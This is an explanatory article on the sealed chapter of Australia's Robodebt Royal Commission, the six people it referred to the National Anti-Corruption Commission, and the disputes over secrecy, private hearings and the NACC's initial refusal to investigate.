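# The sealed chapter of the Robodebt Royal Commission and the people it referred

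## What the sealed chapter was and whom it referred

Robodebt is the popular name for an automated scheme through which the Australian government raised debts against current and former welfare recipients from 2015 to 2019. The scheme was unlawful, and many of the people it pursued owed nothing. A royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported on it in July 2023. The commission delivered a confidential chapter, the "sealed chapter", with its public report. The chapter's referrals passed information about individuals to bodies that could investigate, discipline or prosecute them, but were not findings of guilt.

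The sealed chapter referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), Australia's federal anti-corruption body. They were Scott Morrison, a former prime minister, and five people who had been senior public servants during the scheme: Kathryn Campbell, Catherine Halbert, Annette Musolino, Serena Wilson and Mark Withnell. The NACC investigated and concluded in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) that Wilson and Withnell had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four had not acted corruptly. The report came out on 11 March 2026, and the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, tabled the sealed chapter in parliament the next day.

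### Income averaging

Australian welfare recipients report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit for that fortnight falls once those earnings pass a set amount. Employers report wages to the tax office for the whole year or for any part of it they specify. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits through its Centrelink offices, had compared the two sets of figures for years before Robodebt. DHS treated a gap between them as a reason to review the file. An officer would contact the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, ask the employer for detailed pay records. DHS reviewed about 20,000 files a year this way, according to the royal commission's overview of the scheme, which appears in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

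Under Robodebt, DHS planned 866,857 reviews covering three past financial years and meant to do most of them without an officer. A letter told the recipient to go online and explain the gap. If the recipient did not reply, or could not document a different figure, the system used income averaging, which divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights in the period and treated each share as that fortnight's earnings. Answering honestly could also trigger averaging. The letter asked recipients to confirm the employer's name and the amount earned, but DHS did not warn them that if they did, it would average the amount and raise a debt from it.

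Someone might earn $13,000 over 13 fortnights of work, then lose the job and draw benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights of the year, correctly reporting no income in any of them. The system spreads the $13,000 over all 26 fortnights, or $500 each, and so calculates 13 × $500 = $6,500 of undeclared income for the fortnights on benefits, when the true figure is zero. The debt would be less than $6,500, because it equals the benefit that someone earning $500 a fortnight would have lost, but all of it would be false. Averaging also understates what the person earned while working, but this doesn't offset the error, because DHS paid no benefit in those fortnights and so had nothing to adjust in the person's favour.

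If this employer had given the exact dates of the job, the system would have spread the $13,000 over 13 fortnights and found no discrepancy. But employers did not have to give dates more specific than the financial year. Even with the correct dates, an average can misstate a person's income in a given fortnight, because many people on benefits work irregular hours.

Averaging was unlawful because the Social Security Act 1991 bases entitlement on a person's actual income in each fortnight. It does so because the payments are meant to support people in the weeks when they earn little or nothing. An annual average doesn't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, so it cannot prove an overpayment on its own. Yet under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the average for periods up to five years back, when DHS had told them on its website to keep payslips for six months. To make the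 method lawful, parliament would have had to retrospectively change the basis on which people had received their benefits.

Officials were warned of the problem before the scheme began. Late in 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services (DSS), which handled welfare policy and law, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 recorded DSS's view that the law would have to change. Yet the proposal that a cabinet committee approved on 25 March 2015 left out averaging and said that no legislation was necessary. In early 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the scheme and concluded that it operated consistently with the law, while DHS hired the consultancy PwC to help fix the scheme's operational problems. In 2018 a new head of DHS, Renée Leon, raised doubts about the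 scheme's legality with the department's chief lawyer. All six referrals to the NACC came out of these events.

Litigation ended the scheme. *Justice for Robodebt* (Greggery, 2023) recounts how a university student engaged Victoria Legal Aid in 2019 to challenge the scheme in the Federal Court, and how that case and a second one succeeded late that year. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, told the government that aspects of income averaging did not comply with the law. That November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. By then the scheme had recovered more than $750 million from almost 400,000 people, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026).

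### The royal commission and its deadline

The new government elected in May 2022 established the royal commission on 18 August. Its commissioner was Catherine Holmes, a former Chief Justice of the Supreme Court of Queensland. She heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours, and the Commonwealth handed over more than 958,000 documents. On 7 July 2023 she delivered a three-volume report of more than 990 pages, with 57 recommendations. The sealed chapter was not part of the bound report.

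Holmes received two extensions, and the second seems to have been meant to let her refer people to the NACC. By the account of Justin Greggery, the senior counsel assisting who led the commission's questioning of witnesses, the first extension ran to 30 June 2023 and the second gave Holmes time to refer individuals to the NACC, which opened on 1 July. He misremembers the final date as 3 July; the official deadline was 7 July. Dreyfus, then Attorney-General, gave no such reason when he announced the change in *Extension of the Robodebt Royal Commission*, writing only that Holmes had advised that "a further short extension was needed". Press coverage at the time, including Bajkowski (2023), *Robodebt royal commission report delayed again*, suggested that the commission needed time to let people answer proposed findings against them. Both explanations may be true, but Greggery worked on the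 commission and the dates fit his version, since the NACC received its referrals on 6 July, five days after it opened and a day before the report went to the Governor-General.

### How the chapter worked in law

A royal commission can inquire and report, but it cannot convict, fine or dismiss anyone, so if Holmes wanted individuals to face consequences, she had to give what she had learned to someone else. She could give it to the NACC under section 6P(2B) of the Royal Commissions Act 1902, which covers information that relates, or may relate, to the NACC's functions. Holmes considered that the information about the six might give rise to a "corruption issue", the statutory term for a question of whether a person has engaged in corrupt conduct. This is a low threshold, because it requires only that there be a question for the NACC to answer.

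In her preface to the report, Holmes describes referrals of information "for further investigation by other bodies", intended in part to hold individuals to account. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme was less exact on the day it delivered the report, when it announced that the sealed chapter "recommends referrals of individuals for civil and criminal prosecution". That wording sounds as if Holmes had already decided that the people in the chapter should face court.

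During the inquiry, before the public knew who was concerned, the commission sent people notices of the findings it proposed to make about them, so that they could respond. It also sent notices of referral to those facing referral. The NACC received copies of both notices and the correspondence that followed as part of a package for each person. Each package consisted of a letter and a USB drive holding exhibits, transcripts and many thousands of other documents.

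A direction attached to the chapter prohibited publishing its contents or the identities of the people in it. Holmes had asked that the chapter stay sealed so as not to prejudice later court cases, according to her letter, which Dreyfus quotes in *Robodebt Royal Commission Confidential Chapter*. The direction did not stop the bodies that received the chapter from doing their work, and the NACC interpreted it as allowing the NACC to publish its own report, including names.

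The three public volumes contained many adverse findings about named people. These were Holmes's conclusions, on the evidence before her, about what someone knew or did. They could damage a reputation but carried no penalty. Referrals were separate from these findings and meant for a different audience, and readers of the public report could not tell which of the people it criticised Holmes had also referred.

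Referrals are harder to distinguish from findings inside the sealed chapter, because Holmes stated many of her grounds for referral as conclusions. The extracts that the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) reproduces under the heading of royal commission findings include flat assertions of dishonesty against Musolino, whom it later cleared. In the more tentative entry on Morrison, Holmes ends by saying that the evidence "raises for consideration" whether he knew that a cabinet proposal was misleading or dishonestly failed to ask. The NACC found that he had not acted corruptly. The entries on Halbert and Wilson are the best guide to how much weight to give such passages. Both open with practically the same sentence, about misleading the Ombudsman in 2017, and rest on nearly the same grounds. After taking evidence from both women and others, the NACC cleared Halbert and found that Wilson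 had engaged in corrupt conduct.

These passages come from a document that is short compared with the 990-page main report. The NACC's page references place its six referrals between pages 5 and 22, in alphabetical order from Campbell to Withnell. Some entries give a conclusion and then the facts behind it. The entry on Withnell, whom the NACC found to have engaged in corrupt conduct, is more like a narrative of how the cabinet proposal developed. When Rowland presented the chapter on 12 March 2026, the House of Representatives (2026) recorded it under the title "Robodebt Scheme—Royal Commission—Report—Referrals" and made it a Parliamentary Paper, part of parliament's permanent published series.

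### The bodies that received it

No single body could deal with everything in the chapter. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) notes that, according to the report's covering letter, Holmes would send the relevant parts to the heads of several federal agencies, the Australian Public Service Commissioner, the NACC, the Australian Federal Police and the President of the Law Society of the Australian Capital Territory (ACT). These bodies have quite different powers, and most cannot punish anyone directly.

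| Receiving body | Kind of matter | What it could impose |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Federal Police (AFP) | Possible criminal offences | No penalty of its own. It can gather evidence for a prosecution, but only a court can convict and sentence. |
| National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) | Possible corrupt conduct involving federal officials, ministers included | No penalty. It can compel documents and testimony, make and publish findings, and refer a person to prosecutors. |
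| Australian Public Service Commission (APSC) | Possible breaches of the public service Code of Conduct | A finding of breach. Sanctions are for the employing department and reach only serving staff. |
| Heads of departments | Alleged wrongdoing by departmental staff | For serving staff, anything from a reprimand to a pay cut, demotion or dismissal. |
| Law Society of the ACT | Professional conduct of lawyers | Professional discipline. A serious case can go to a tribunal, with the right to practise at stake. |

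One person could appear in more than one part of the chapter. In an earlier statement on the referrals, the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) wrote that it had "become aware" that five of the six people referred to it were also before the APSC. These were presumably the five public servants, since the Code of Conduct does not bind ministers. The overlap was later one reason the NACC doubted that it needed to investigate.

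Discipline did little to people who had already left the public service. Wilson retired in August 2018, and Withnell had retired by the time he gave the royal commission his statement in October 2022, so neither of the two people whom the NACC eventually found to have acted corruptly could be demoted or dismissed. In recommendation 23.7 of the public report (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023), Holmes called for amendments to make clear that the Public Service Commissioner could inquire into former agency heads, and to allow a formal disciplinary declaration against former heads and former staff. Rowland told parliament that every investigation stemming from the royal commission had finished by the day the chapter became public.

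### The six people referred to the NACC

The offices below are the ones that each person held at the time of the events in the referral.

| Person | Office | NACC's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Morrison | Minister for Social Services, December 2014 to September 2015 | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell | Secretary (head) of DHS, April 2011 to September 2017 | No corrupt conduct |
| Catherine Halbert | Group Manager, Payments Policy, DSS, March 2014 to December 2017; at times Acting Deputy Secretary | No corrupt conduct |
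| Annette Musolino | Chief Counsel, DHS, April 2015 to January 2019 | No corrupt conduct |
| Serena Wilson | Deputy Secretary, Social Security, DSS, January 2015 to June 2018 | Serious corrupt conduct, for intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017 |
| Mark Withnell | General Manager, Business Integrity, DHS, December 2008 to August 2017 | Serious corrupt conduct, for intentionally misleading DSS officers in 2015 |

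Three of the six, Campbell, Withnell and Musolino, worked in the department that designed and ran Robodebt. The idea took shape in Withnell's division. He reported to a deputy secretary, Malisa Golightly, who worked under Campbell. Musolino was the department's most senior lawyer. Wilson and Halbert worked in a different department, whose lawyers had questioned averaging in 2014. Halbert ran one of the two groups in Wilson's division. Morrison was the minister who received the proposal for approval in February 2015, and he took it to the cabinet committee the following month.

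Some of them later rose to higher posts. Morrison became Treasurer in 2015 and was prime minister from August 2018 to May 2022, so he led the government when the scheme ended, but his referral concerned his nine months as social services minister. Campbell moved to head DSS in December 2017 and the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade in 2021, but her referral concerned the job she held before those moves. The NACC cleared both of them. It did not refer Wilson or Withnell to prosecutors because it judged that there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

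## Whether the chapter and the hearings should have been public

The chapter that Rowland tabled had been sealed for 32 months. During that time people knew that Holmes had referred individuals to other bodies, but no official source would name them. In 2025 the NACC questioned the six referred persons, also in private. Critics attacked both decisions as secretive, though different people made them under different laws.

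### The case for sealing the chapter

Holmes gave one reason for the seal in the letter that Dreyfus quotes: publication could harm a later lawsuit or prosecution.

The risk is clearest in a jury trial, where jurors must decide from the evidence in court whether a defendant acted dishonestly. In the chapter, Holmes, a former chief justice, wrote that Musolino had acted dishonestly. A juror who had read that would already know Holmes's answer to the main question in the case, and she might have relied on material that was inadmissible in court. Defence lawyers could also cite such publicity in asking a judge to delay or stop a trial, so the seal protected prosecutors as much as defendants. The NACC later cleared Musolino of corrupt conduct.

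One reply is that the public volumes had already damaged reputations. The Conversation reported when the report was released that these volumes found Morrison had "allowed Cabinet to be misled" and Campbell had stayed silent about the proposal's misleading effect. The commission also counted 686,161 viewers of its livestreamed hearings. Morrison rejected the findings against him as wrong and unsubstantiated, and the NACC eventually cleared both him and Campbell.

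But on Morrison, at least, the chapter went further than the public volumes, and on the point that a criminal court would have had to decide. Holmes found publicly that Morrison had failed to make sure cabinet was properly informed, which a minister could do through carelessness. In the sealed entry, she considered whether he knew that cabinet was being misled or had dishonestly avoided finding out. Publishing that entry before the NACC had cleared him would have added to the risk she had accepted by publishing the rest of the report.

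Holmes's reason for sealing the chapter justifies withholding the grounds for each referral more than the number of people referred and the bodies she referred them to. It is hard to see how publishing those two facts could harm a trial. The Royal Commissions Act lets a commission specify how material may be published, so she could have released an outline and sealed the rest.

Fairness to the people named is a separate argument. The six had given evidence to the royal commission and had a chance to answer its proposed findings, but they did not have a decision on the allegations from a body set up to make one. Courts routinely name defendants before trial, but a criminal charge normally follows an assessment of whether the evidence could support a conviction. A referral to the NACC required only a question for the NACC to answer.

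Halbert and Musolino probably gained most from the seal. If the chapter had come out in July 2023, the public would have known for more than two and a half years that a former chief justice had said Halbert knowingly misled the Ombudsman and Musolino gave dishonest legal advice. Instead, readers got the allegations and the answers together in the NACC's report, which cleared both women. The former prime minister had less to gain, since the public volumes had already criticised him by name. Even so, on the day the NACC confirmed his referral, Morrison (2026) was able to announce in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* that it had cleared him.

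This is an argument for waiting until someone has decided the allegations. It can't justify keeping the chapter closed for good, and the government never proposed to do that.

### What the secrecy cost

Because the public volumes did not show whom Holmes had referred, suspicion fell on everyone they criticised, including two former ministers. The public report had found that Stuart Robert, a former minister for government services, cited statistics he knew could not be right. Robert had argued that he was obliged to defend a government program. The report had also found that Alan Tudge, a former human services minister, abused his power in his use of the media, a finding Tudge strongly rejected. Within days, Robert said he had not received a notice of inclusion in the sealed section and understood that all the notices had gone out. Tudge said he had not been notified either. Neither was among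 the six people referred to the NACC.

Nobody could check their denials against the chapter, so the denials helped them only with people who believed them. Each denial also left fewer people who could have been among the six. Paul Begley, a Melbourne writer with a background in public affairs, used the denials in *The Robodebt six. Is the NACC protecting Scott Morrison?* (2026) to work out that the one politician among the six was probably Morrison. He was right, but he also wrote that all six had been referred "with recommendations for civil and criminal prosecution", when Holmes had sent the NACC information that might raise a corruption issue. Six weeks later the NACC cleared Morrison. By then the seal no longer protected his name, but it still kept readers from seeing the wording that would have shown how tentative the entry on him was.

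The Australian news agency AAP also made mistakes about the referrals. In *Secret chapter on robodebt scheme could be unsealed*, published in November 2024, Wong wrote that the chapter was believed to have referred six public servants for criminal or civil prosecution. But one of the six was a politician, and the body that received all six referrals cannot prosecute anyone.

People who had received false debts had a different complaint, that they could not judge whether a decision to act or not to act was reasonable. They knew that the police, the NACC and the public service regulator were dealing with referrals, but not what Holmes had asked those bodies to look at. In Farmer News' *Name public servants linked to robodebt* (2025), Helen Haines, an independent member of parliament, argued that the six should be named and the NACC's investigation held in public, because people had died as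 a result of the scheme and those involved had to be accountable.

Her argument is stronger on the investigation than on the names. From a list of six names, victims would have learned whom to blame but not whether the blame was deserved, and the NACC eventually found that four of the six had not acted corruptly. To judge the bodies that received the referrals, victims needed the allegations themselves, which were the part most likely to cause trouble in court. The seal also did not prevent all scrutiny. When the NACC at first declined to investigate, many members of the public complained without having read the chapter, and their complaints led to the decision being reconsidered.

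The seal was also hard to reconcile with Holmes's aim of holding individuals to account, which she hoped would remind public servants why integrity matters. Officials did not know who had been referred or why, so they could draw only a general lesson from the referrals.

### From sealing to tabling

On 4 July 2023, Holmes directed under section 6D(3) of the Royal Commissions Act that the chapter not be published. Anyone who breached the direction faced a fine or up to 12 months in prison. On the day the report was released, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that he did not have the chapter but that the head of his department did. The government left the chapter out of its formal response to the royal commission. Amanda Rishworth, then the social services minister, explained that the appropriate authorities were investigating the matters it covered.

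At least one person, who gave only the name John, requested the chapter under freedom of information law. He applied on 2 November 2023 through Right to Know, a website that publishes such requests. Five days later officials told him about Holmes's direction and invited him to withdraw. He did not, and they refused the request on 4 December. The Attorney-General's Department's *Freedom of Information Request FOI23/618* (2023) gives two grounds for the refusal: that disclosure could prejudice an investigation into a possible breach of the law, and that the Freedom of Information Act exempts any document whose disclosure would contravene a royal commission's direction. The second ground applied whether or not releasing the chapter would harm anyone, so while the direction stood, a request could not test whether Holmes's reason for it was still good.

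On 7 November 2024 Dreyfus announced that the government proposed to release the chapter "in the interests of transparency and accountability". He wrote that civil and criminal matters were by then "largely complete" and that the government had planned to table the chapter that week. But a week earlier the NACC Inspector had recommended that someone new decide whether to investigate the six people, and the NACC had agreed. Dreyfus said the government would first ask the new decision-maker whether tabling the chapter could prejudice any current or future NACC decision.

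The delay lasted 16 months. The NACC opened its investigation in April 2025 and reported on 11 March 2026. Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek then announced in *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report* that, with all the investigations complete, the government would table the chapter. Rowland tabled it on the morning of 12 March. The House of Representatives heard her statement and a reply from Julian Leeser, then adjourned that afternoon until 23 March.

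The justification for secrecy widened over time. Holmes was concerned about court cases. Dreyfus withheld the chapter pending a decision by the NACC, which is not a court. When Rowland tabled it, she told parliament that it had been important to let "each of these processes and investigations" run their course, Canberra Daily reported. Those included disciplinary inquiries, which are not heard by juries. An investigator may have good reasons to keep allegations from witnesses who have yet to give evidence, but Holmes gave a different reason in her letter, and the ministers did not explain this one in their statements.

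No one has prosecuted any of the six, but nobody could have ruled out trials in July 2023, when the receiving bodies had barely begun considering the referrals. Prosecution was still possible in February 2025, when Geoffrey Nettle, the former High Court judge who reconsidered the referrals for the NACC, gave it as one reason to investigate. Holmes's reason for the seal, to protect possible trials, was weakest in the months before November 2024, because the NACC had decided against investigating and other legal matters were winding up. Had the government acted a few weeks sooner, it could have published the chapter on the terms Holmes had set. But it would have been publishing allegations against six people that the NACC had not examined, and four of those people would have waited until 2026 for an answer.

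### The private hearings

Parliament had made private hearings the norm before the NACC opened. Under section 73 of the NACC Act, the NACC may hold a hearing in public only if exceptional circumstances justify it and a public hearing is in the public interest. The New Daily (2022) reported that an official from Dreyfus's department told a parliamentary hearing that Dreyfus had asked for the "exceptional circumstances" test. Dreyfus later proposed to open the chapter, but the test helped keep the NACC's hearings closed. A submission to parliament had warned that the phrase was ambiguous and that well-funded people under investigation would go to court to block public hearings.

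The Robodebt hearings ran over 35 sitting days between 5 August and 3 October 2025. The six referred persons and 33 other witnesses gave evidence. Kylie Kilgour, the Deputy Commissioner who led the investigation, explained why she held the hearings in private in an appendix to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report. She found no exceptional circumstances to justify open hearings. A referral from a royal commission was not exceptional in itself, she reasoned, because royal commissions often identify matters that need further investigation. On the public interest, she considered that open hearings could prejudice later prosecutions and unfairly harm the reputation, privacy, safety or wellbeing of the people involved, including witnesses. She added that public commentary already reflected misunderstandings about the referrals, which open hearings could entrench before the facts were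 established.

Her point about prosecutions is stronger than it appears in the appendix. The NACC can compel witnesses to answer, and the law then keeps some of those answers out of a criminal trial. If the hearings had been open, future jurors could have watched a witness make an admission that prosecutors could not present at trial. This was a real possibility, since the report records that key admissions made during the investigation are inadmissible in criminal proceedings.

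Begley replied to Kilgour in Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*. He pointed to Eddie Obeid, Ian Macdonald and Daryl Maguire, three former New South Wales politicians who were convicted after giving evidence at public hearings of the state's anti-corruption commission. These cases show that a public hearing need not prevent a conviction. But they are little evidence of how often publicity weakens a prosecution, because a list of convictions leaves out cases that collapsed or never reached court.

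He also argued that Kilgour had more freedom than she used, because section 73 contains a non-exhaustive list of matters that the NACC may consider, including the benefit of exposing corrupt conduct to the public. The list is indeed non-exhaustive, but that also allowed her to consider the risk to prosecutions, which Begley criticised her for adding. Exceptional circumstances are still required, however strong the public interest.

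Begley is more persuasive when he says that the Act leaves "exceptional circumstances" undefined, so Kilgour had to decide what the words meant. Her explanation is thin. She says why a referral from a royal commission is not exceptional, but this one had features that few others share. It concerned a former prime minister and a scheme that had affected hundreds of thousands of people, and the NACC was investigating only because its Inspector had found fault with how the NACC first handled the matter. She does not explain in the appendix why these facts, taken together, were not exceptional. She wrote that she kept the question under constant review, but she did not describe any development she had weighed.

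The arguments about reputation are more evenly balanced. Begley noted that the NACC's report names the witnesses, so closed hearings did not keep them anonymous. But closed hearings did spare witnesses from facing accusations in public before anyone had decided whether the accusations were true. The six had already been questioned in public at the royal commission, so public hearings would have done them less new harm than they would have done to someone who had never been named.

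Kilgour's concern about misinformed commentary is harder to accept. Some of the misunderstandings she described were about the nature of the referrals, and arose partly because the chapter was sealed. Sealing the chapter had therefore helped create a reason to hold the hearings in private. She may still have been right that daily coverage of incomplete evidence would have made matters worse, but the NACC could have corrected some of the errors by explaining more clearly what a referral was.

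Closed hearings also disadvantaged the people the NACC cleared. Its conclusion that Morrison had not acted corruptly rests partly on sworn evidence he gave in private, where the public could not see counsel test it. Begley dismissed as self-serving the accounts that the NACC had accepted, and readers who share his suspicion can check it only against the NACC's written report.

At a conference in Melbourne in October 2025, Kilgour said the NACC would certainly hold a public hearing, but "we just don't have the right matter". The public knew so little about the Robodebt investigation that on 28 January 2026 Begley was still urging the NACC to open its hearings, almost four months after the last one had finished.

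## Whether a corruption investigation was needed on top of police and disciplinary inquiries

On 16 April 2024, nine months after the NACC received the six referrals, Deputy Commissioner Nicole Rose decided to take no action on any of them. The NACC told the six referred persons on 22 April and the public on 6 June.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) wrote in its announcement that the royal commission had already "fully explored" the conduct and that the NACC was unlikely to find significant new evidence. Without such evidence, a second investigation risked producing a conflicting result and would put the same people through the process again. The NACC also wrote that the Australian Public Service Commission, which was dealing with five of the six people, could impose sanctions. The NACC itself could only make a finding of corrupt conduct, which would not provide a remedy to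 people who had received false debts.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) may investigate only if it thinks an issue could involve serious or systemic corrupt conduct, but the law never requires it to investigate, or even to consider a referral, whoever sends it. The NACC received 3,189 referrals in its first year, and staff assigned to Robodebt would have had less time for allegations that nobody had yet examined.

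In September 2023 the NACC officer who first assessed the referrals recommended corruption investigations into the five public servants and a preliminary investigation into the sixth person. A more senior staff member disagreed and changed the recommendation on the five to no action. The NACC described this in submissions that it later released with Robertson's *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission* (2025). The documents identify the sixth person only by number, but he was not a public servant, so he must be Morrison. Another deputy commissioner, Ben Gauntlett, spent months reviewing the evidence on him. Gauntlett and Rose also met a former senior member of the royal commission's staff, who saw no obvious gaps in the commission's evidence. In March 2024 Gauntlett noted a "lack of direct evidence of deliberate wrongdoing" by Morrison, whom the NACC eventually cleared.

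The submissions also confirm that the five people before the APSC were the five public servants. The royal commission cannot have referred all five to the APSC itself, because it referred only serving staff there, and Wilson and Withnell had already retired. The NACC later found that those two had acted corruptly.

### What the police and the other bodies did

The police inquiry concerned only whether a witness had given false testimony to the royal commission, an offence under section 6H of the Royal Commissions Act. The AFP received the allegations in July 2023, reviewed the evidence, including additional documents that the royal commission had received, and closed the case in July 2024. To prove the offence, prosecutors must show that the witness meant to mislead. The AFP's *Update on Robodebt allegations* said police had not found enough admissible evidence of intent. It did not name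 the witness.

That offence concerns what someone told Holmes's inquiry. Even a conviction would not have settled whether officials misled cabinet in 2015 or the Ombudsman in 2017, which were among the questions Holmes had sent to the NACC. The AFP mentioned no investigation of those events in its statement.

The APSC's inquiry came closer to covering what a corruption investigation would. In July 2023 the APSC set up a taskforce to support independent reviewers, who decided whether people had breached the public service Code of Conduct. Stephen Sedgwick handled current and former staff, and Penny Shakespeare handled former agency heads. The royal commission had referred only serving staff to the APSC, because only they could be punished for a breach. This would have let the most senior people escape by leaving, so the APSC widened the inquiry to be fair to serving staff. Agency heads could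 refer former staff who had last worked for them, and the Minister for the Public Service referred former agency heads on the advice of the country's most senior public servant. The taskforce received 16 referrals.

Some former agency heads made submissions about the reviewers' powers, and it became apparent that the Public Service Act did not clearly allow the APSC to investigate former heads. Holmes had recommended fixing this a year earlier. Parliament passed an amendment on 22 August 2024, which also validated the reviews of former heads that had begun after 7 July 2023, according to the APSC's account of the taskforce. Without the amendment, Shakespeare's findings would have been open to challenge.

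On 13 September 2024, the APSC published the reviewers' findings of 97 breaches by 12 people. ACOSS, the national welfare advocacy body, counted 25 breaches by two former heads of DHS, and Information Age reported the other 72, by ten other officials. The breaches ranged from a lack of care to misleading others. The four people who were still public servants received penalties ranging from reprimands and fines to demotions.

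The APSC named only the two former heads, Kathryn Campbell and her successor, Renée Leon. Campbell accounted for 12 breaches, according to the APSC's *Statement by the Australian Public Service Commissioner*. One criticism was that she had failed to seek legal advice (Wong, 2024, *Calls for 'blinkered' robodebt officials to face music*). The NACC later concluded that she had not acted corruptly. Leon, whom Holmes had not referred to the NACC, replied that her time as secretary had been ended by a government that "did not welcome frank and fearless advice". Gordon de Brouwer, the Public Service Commissioner, said it was "extremely unusual" to name people and called the public naming a "big thing". Neither woman could be disciplined, so the naming seems to have served partly as a substitute for a penalty. Both must also declare the findings if they seek government work again.

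Department heads had agreed to use the taskforce instead of running their own inquiries into the people Holmes had referred for possible Code breaches. They only had to decide penalties for their own staff, after hearing from independent advisers. Which departments disciplined whom is not public.

Even less is known about the Law Society of the ACT. The Canberra Times reported that the society was understood to have received referrals, and Terry Carney, an emeritus professor of law at the University of Sydney, said they concerned "a number of lawyers". It is not publicly known who the lawyers were or whether the society disciplined any of them. Rowland gave an assurance in March 2026 that every investigation had finished, but this applies to the society only if it opened one.

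### Complaints and a conflict of interest

Within a week of the refusal, the NACC Inspector, Gail Furness, had received nearly 900 complaints. By 14 June there were more than 1,200, according to the NACC's *Inspector's Inquiry into the Commission's decision not to Investigate the referrals* (2024). Many accused the NACC of having "disregarded, disrespected or misunderstood" Holmes's referral, according to The Nightly's *Robodebt*, which cites the Inspector's annual report. Others alleged corruption or maladministration. The NACC also received threatening calls and counted about 2,000 social media posts attacking its staff, some urging that staff be killed. It said it had not named Rose as the decision-maker because of the risk to her safety.

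Although Carney had ruled against the government over Robodebt five times as a tribunal member, he was more forgiving of the NACC than most critics. He told The New Daily (*NACC's decision against corruption investigation isn't the end of Robodebt scandal*, 2024) that an investigation would have overlapped with the royal commission and the inquiries under way. But he thought the NACC's explanation was incomplete, because the sealed chapter might contain findings that met the definition of corruption and the public could not know whether it did.

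He also relied on the "very serious remedies and sanctions" that the APSC could apply to the five, but the NACC had misled him and the public about this. The last of the five had left the public service in May, before the NACC announced its refusal, so the APSC could not sanction any of them. A finding of breach could affect only future government work. The four people who received penalties were therefore apparently not among the six. The NACC called its statement a "regrettable but unintentional mistake" and noted that Rose's record of her reasons did not contain the claim about sanctions.

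Furness opened an inquiry on 13 June. It came to focus on Paul Brereton, the former judge who led the NACC, and she engaged Alan Robertson, a retired judge, to examine how Brereton had handled a conflict of interest. She did not set out to decide whether refusing to investigate was right.

Brereton knew one of the six and told colleagues so on 3 July 2023, before the referrals arrived. Four days later, he wrote that he would not be involved in any decisions about that person. Undue Influence's *'Recused' NACC boss Brereton at Robodebt meeting* named the person as Campbell and described close personal ties. The NACC says the relationship was professional and that the two never socialised outside official functions. It cleared Campbell in 2026, after an investigation in which Brereton took no part.

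Brereton delegated the decision to Rose but stayed involved. He drafted the request for legal advice. At a meeting of senior staff on 19 October 2023, he argued that a second inquiry would not appear to add value, then left the room before the others settled on a provisional decision. He later edited the minutes and reworked the public announcement. He also accepted wording proposed by a lawyer for the person he knew, which changed a draft's reference to the NACC "making a finding" that conduct was corrupt to "considering whether" it was. The day before the announcement, he told de Brouwer about it in an email released as Brereton (2024), *Robodebt referrals*.

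The legal test was whether a fair-minded observer might reasonably fear that the decision was not impartial. Robertson concluded that such an observer might, because Rose knew about Brereton's conflict of interest and knew what he thought the NACC should do. Appointing a delegate was not enough, and Brereton should also have stayed out of the discussions and limited how much he learned about the facts.

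In its defence, the NACC pointed out that the senior staff member had recommended no action on the five before the October meeting, without Brereton's involvement. This is some evidence that Rose would have reached the same result without Brereton. But in August Brereton had already told Rose and other colleagues that the assessment should consider whether an investigation would "add value", so they knew his view well before the meeting.

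Furness adopted Robertson's conclusion on 30 October 2024 and found that Brereton had engaged in "officer misconduct". The term sounds more serious than her finding. Under section 184(3) of the NACC Act, it covers anything a staff member does that would be "agency maladministration" if the NACC did it. This ranges from unlawful or corrupt conduct to lawful conduct that arises, even partly, from a mistake of law or fact. Brereton was mistaken about what his conflict of interest required of him. Furness called this an error of judgment, The New Daily (2024) reported, and found neither actual bias nor intentional wrongdoing. She did not criticise Rose.

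Brereton took sole responsibility. In the NACC's statement that day, he called mistakes of law or fact "a professional inevitability" for judges and other decision-makers, and said such findings must be accepted "even when we don't entirely agree with them". The comparison with a judge reversed on appeal is fair for the legal error but less so for the conflict of interest, because he had correctly recognised in July 2023 that he should stay out of decisions about the person he knew, and then failed to do so. He and Rose both resigned in May 2026, two years before their terms were due to end, according to The Point.

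### Nettle's reconsideration

After Furness's report, the NACC's refusal to investigate no longer carried authority, though the report did not show that the refusal was wrong. The NACC had agreed to have an outsider make the decision again, and in December 2024 it appointed Geoffrey Nettle. By then the APSC had finished its work, which made his task slightly harder, because once the APSC has investigated an official's conduct, the NACC may investigate the same conduct only if that is in the public interest.

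On 10 February 2025 Nettle decided that all six referrals raised corruption issues and that the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) should investigate them. He reasoned that the alleged conduct was potentially serious because, if proved, it could amount to a crime. He cited the offences of dishonestly influencing a public official, which then carried up to five years in prison, and of giving false or misleading information to the Commonwealth, which carried up to 12 months. The NACC records that he decided an investigation would be useful whatever it found, because it might produce enough admissible evidence for a prosecution, and if it did not, the NACC could publish that result.

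Like Nettle, Rose thought the allegations were serious. An internal email from October 2023 records her view that all six referrals could involve serious or systemic corrupt conduct. But she thought a finding that brought no penalty or remedy would add little to what the royal commission had done, whereas Nettle thought that establishing whether someone had acted corruptly could itself be in the public interest, even if the answer cleared them.

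On its own, Nettle's argument would justify investigating almost any serious allegation, since every investigation ends either with enough evidence or without it. It is more convincing here because the government planned to publish the chapter. Without an investigation, the four people whom the NACC eventually cleared would have had no decision to cite in response to what Holmes wrote.

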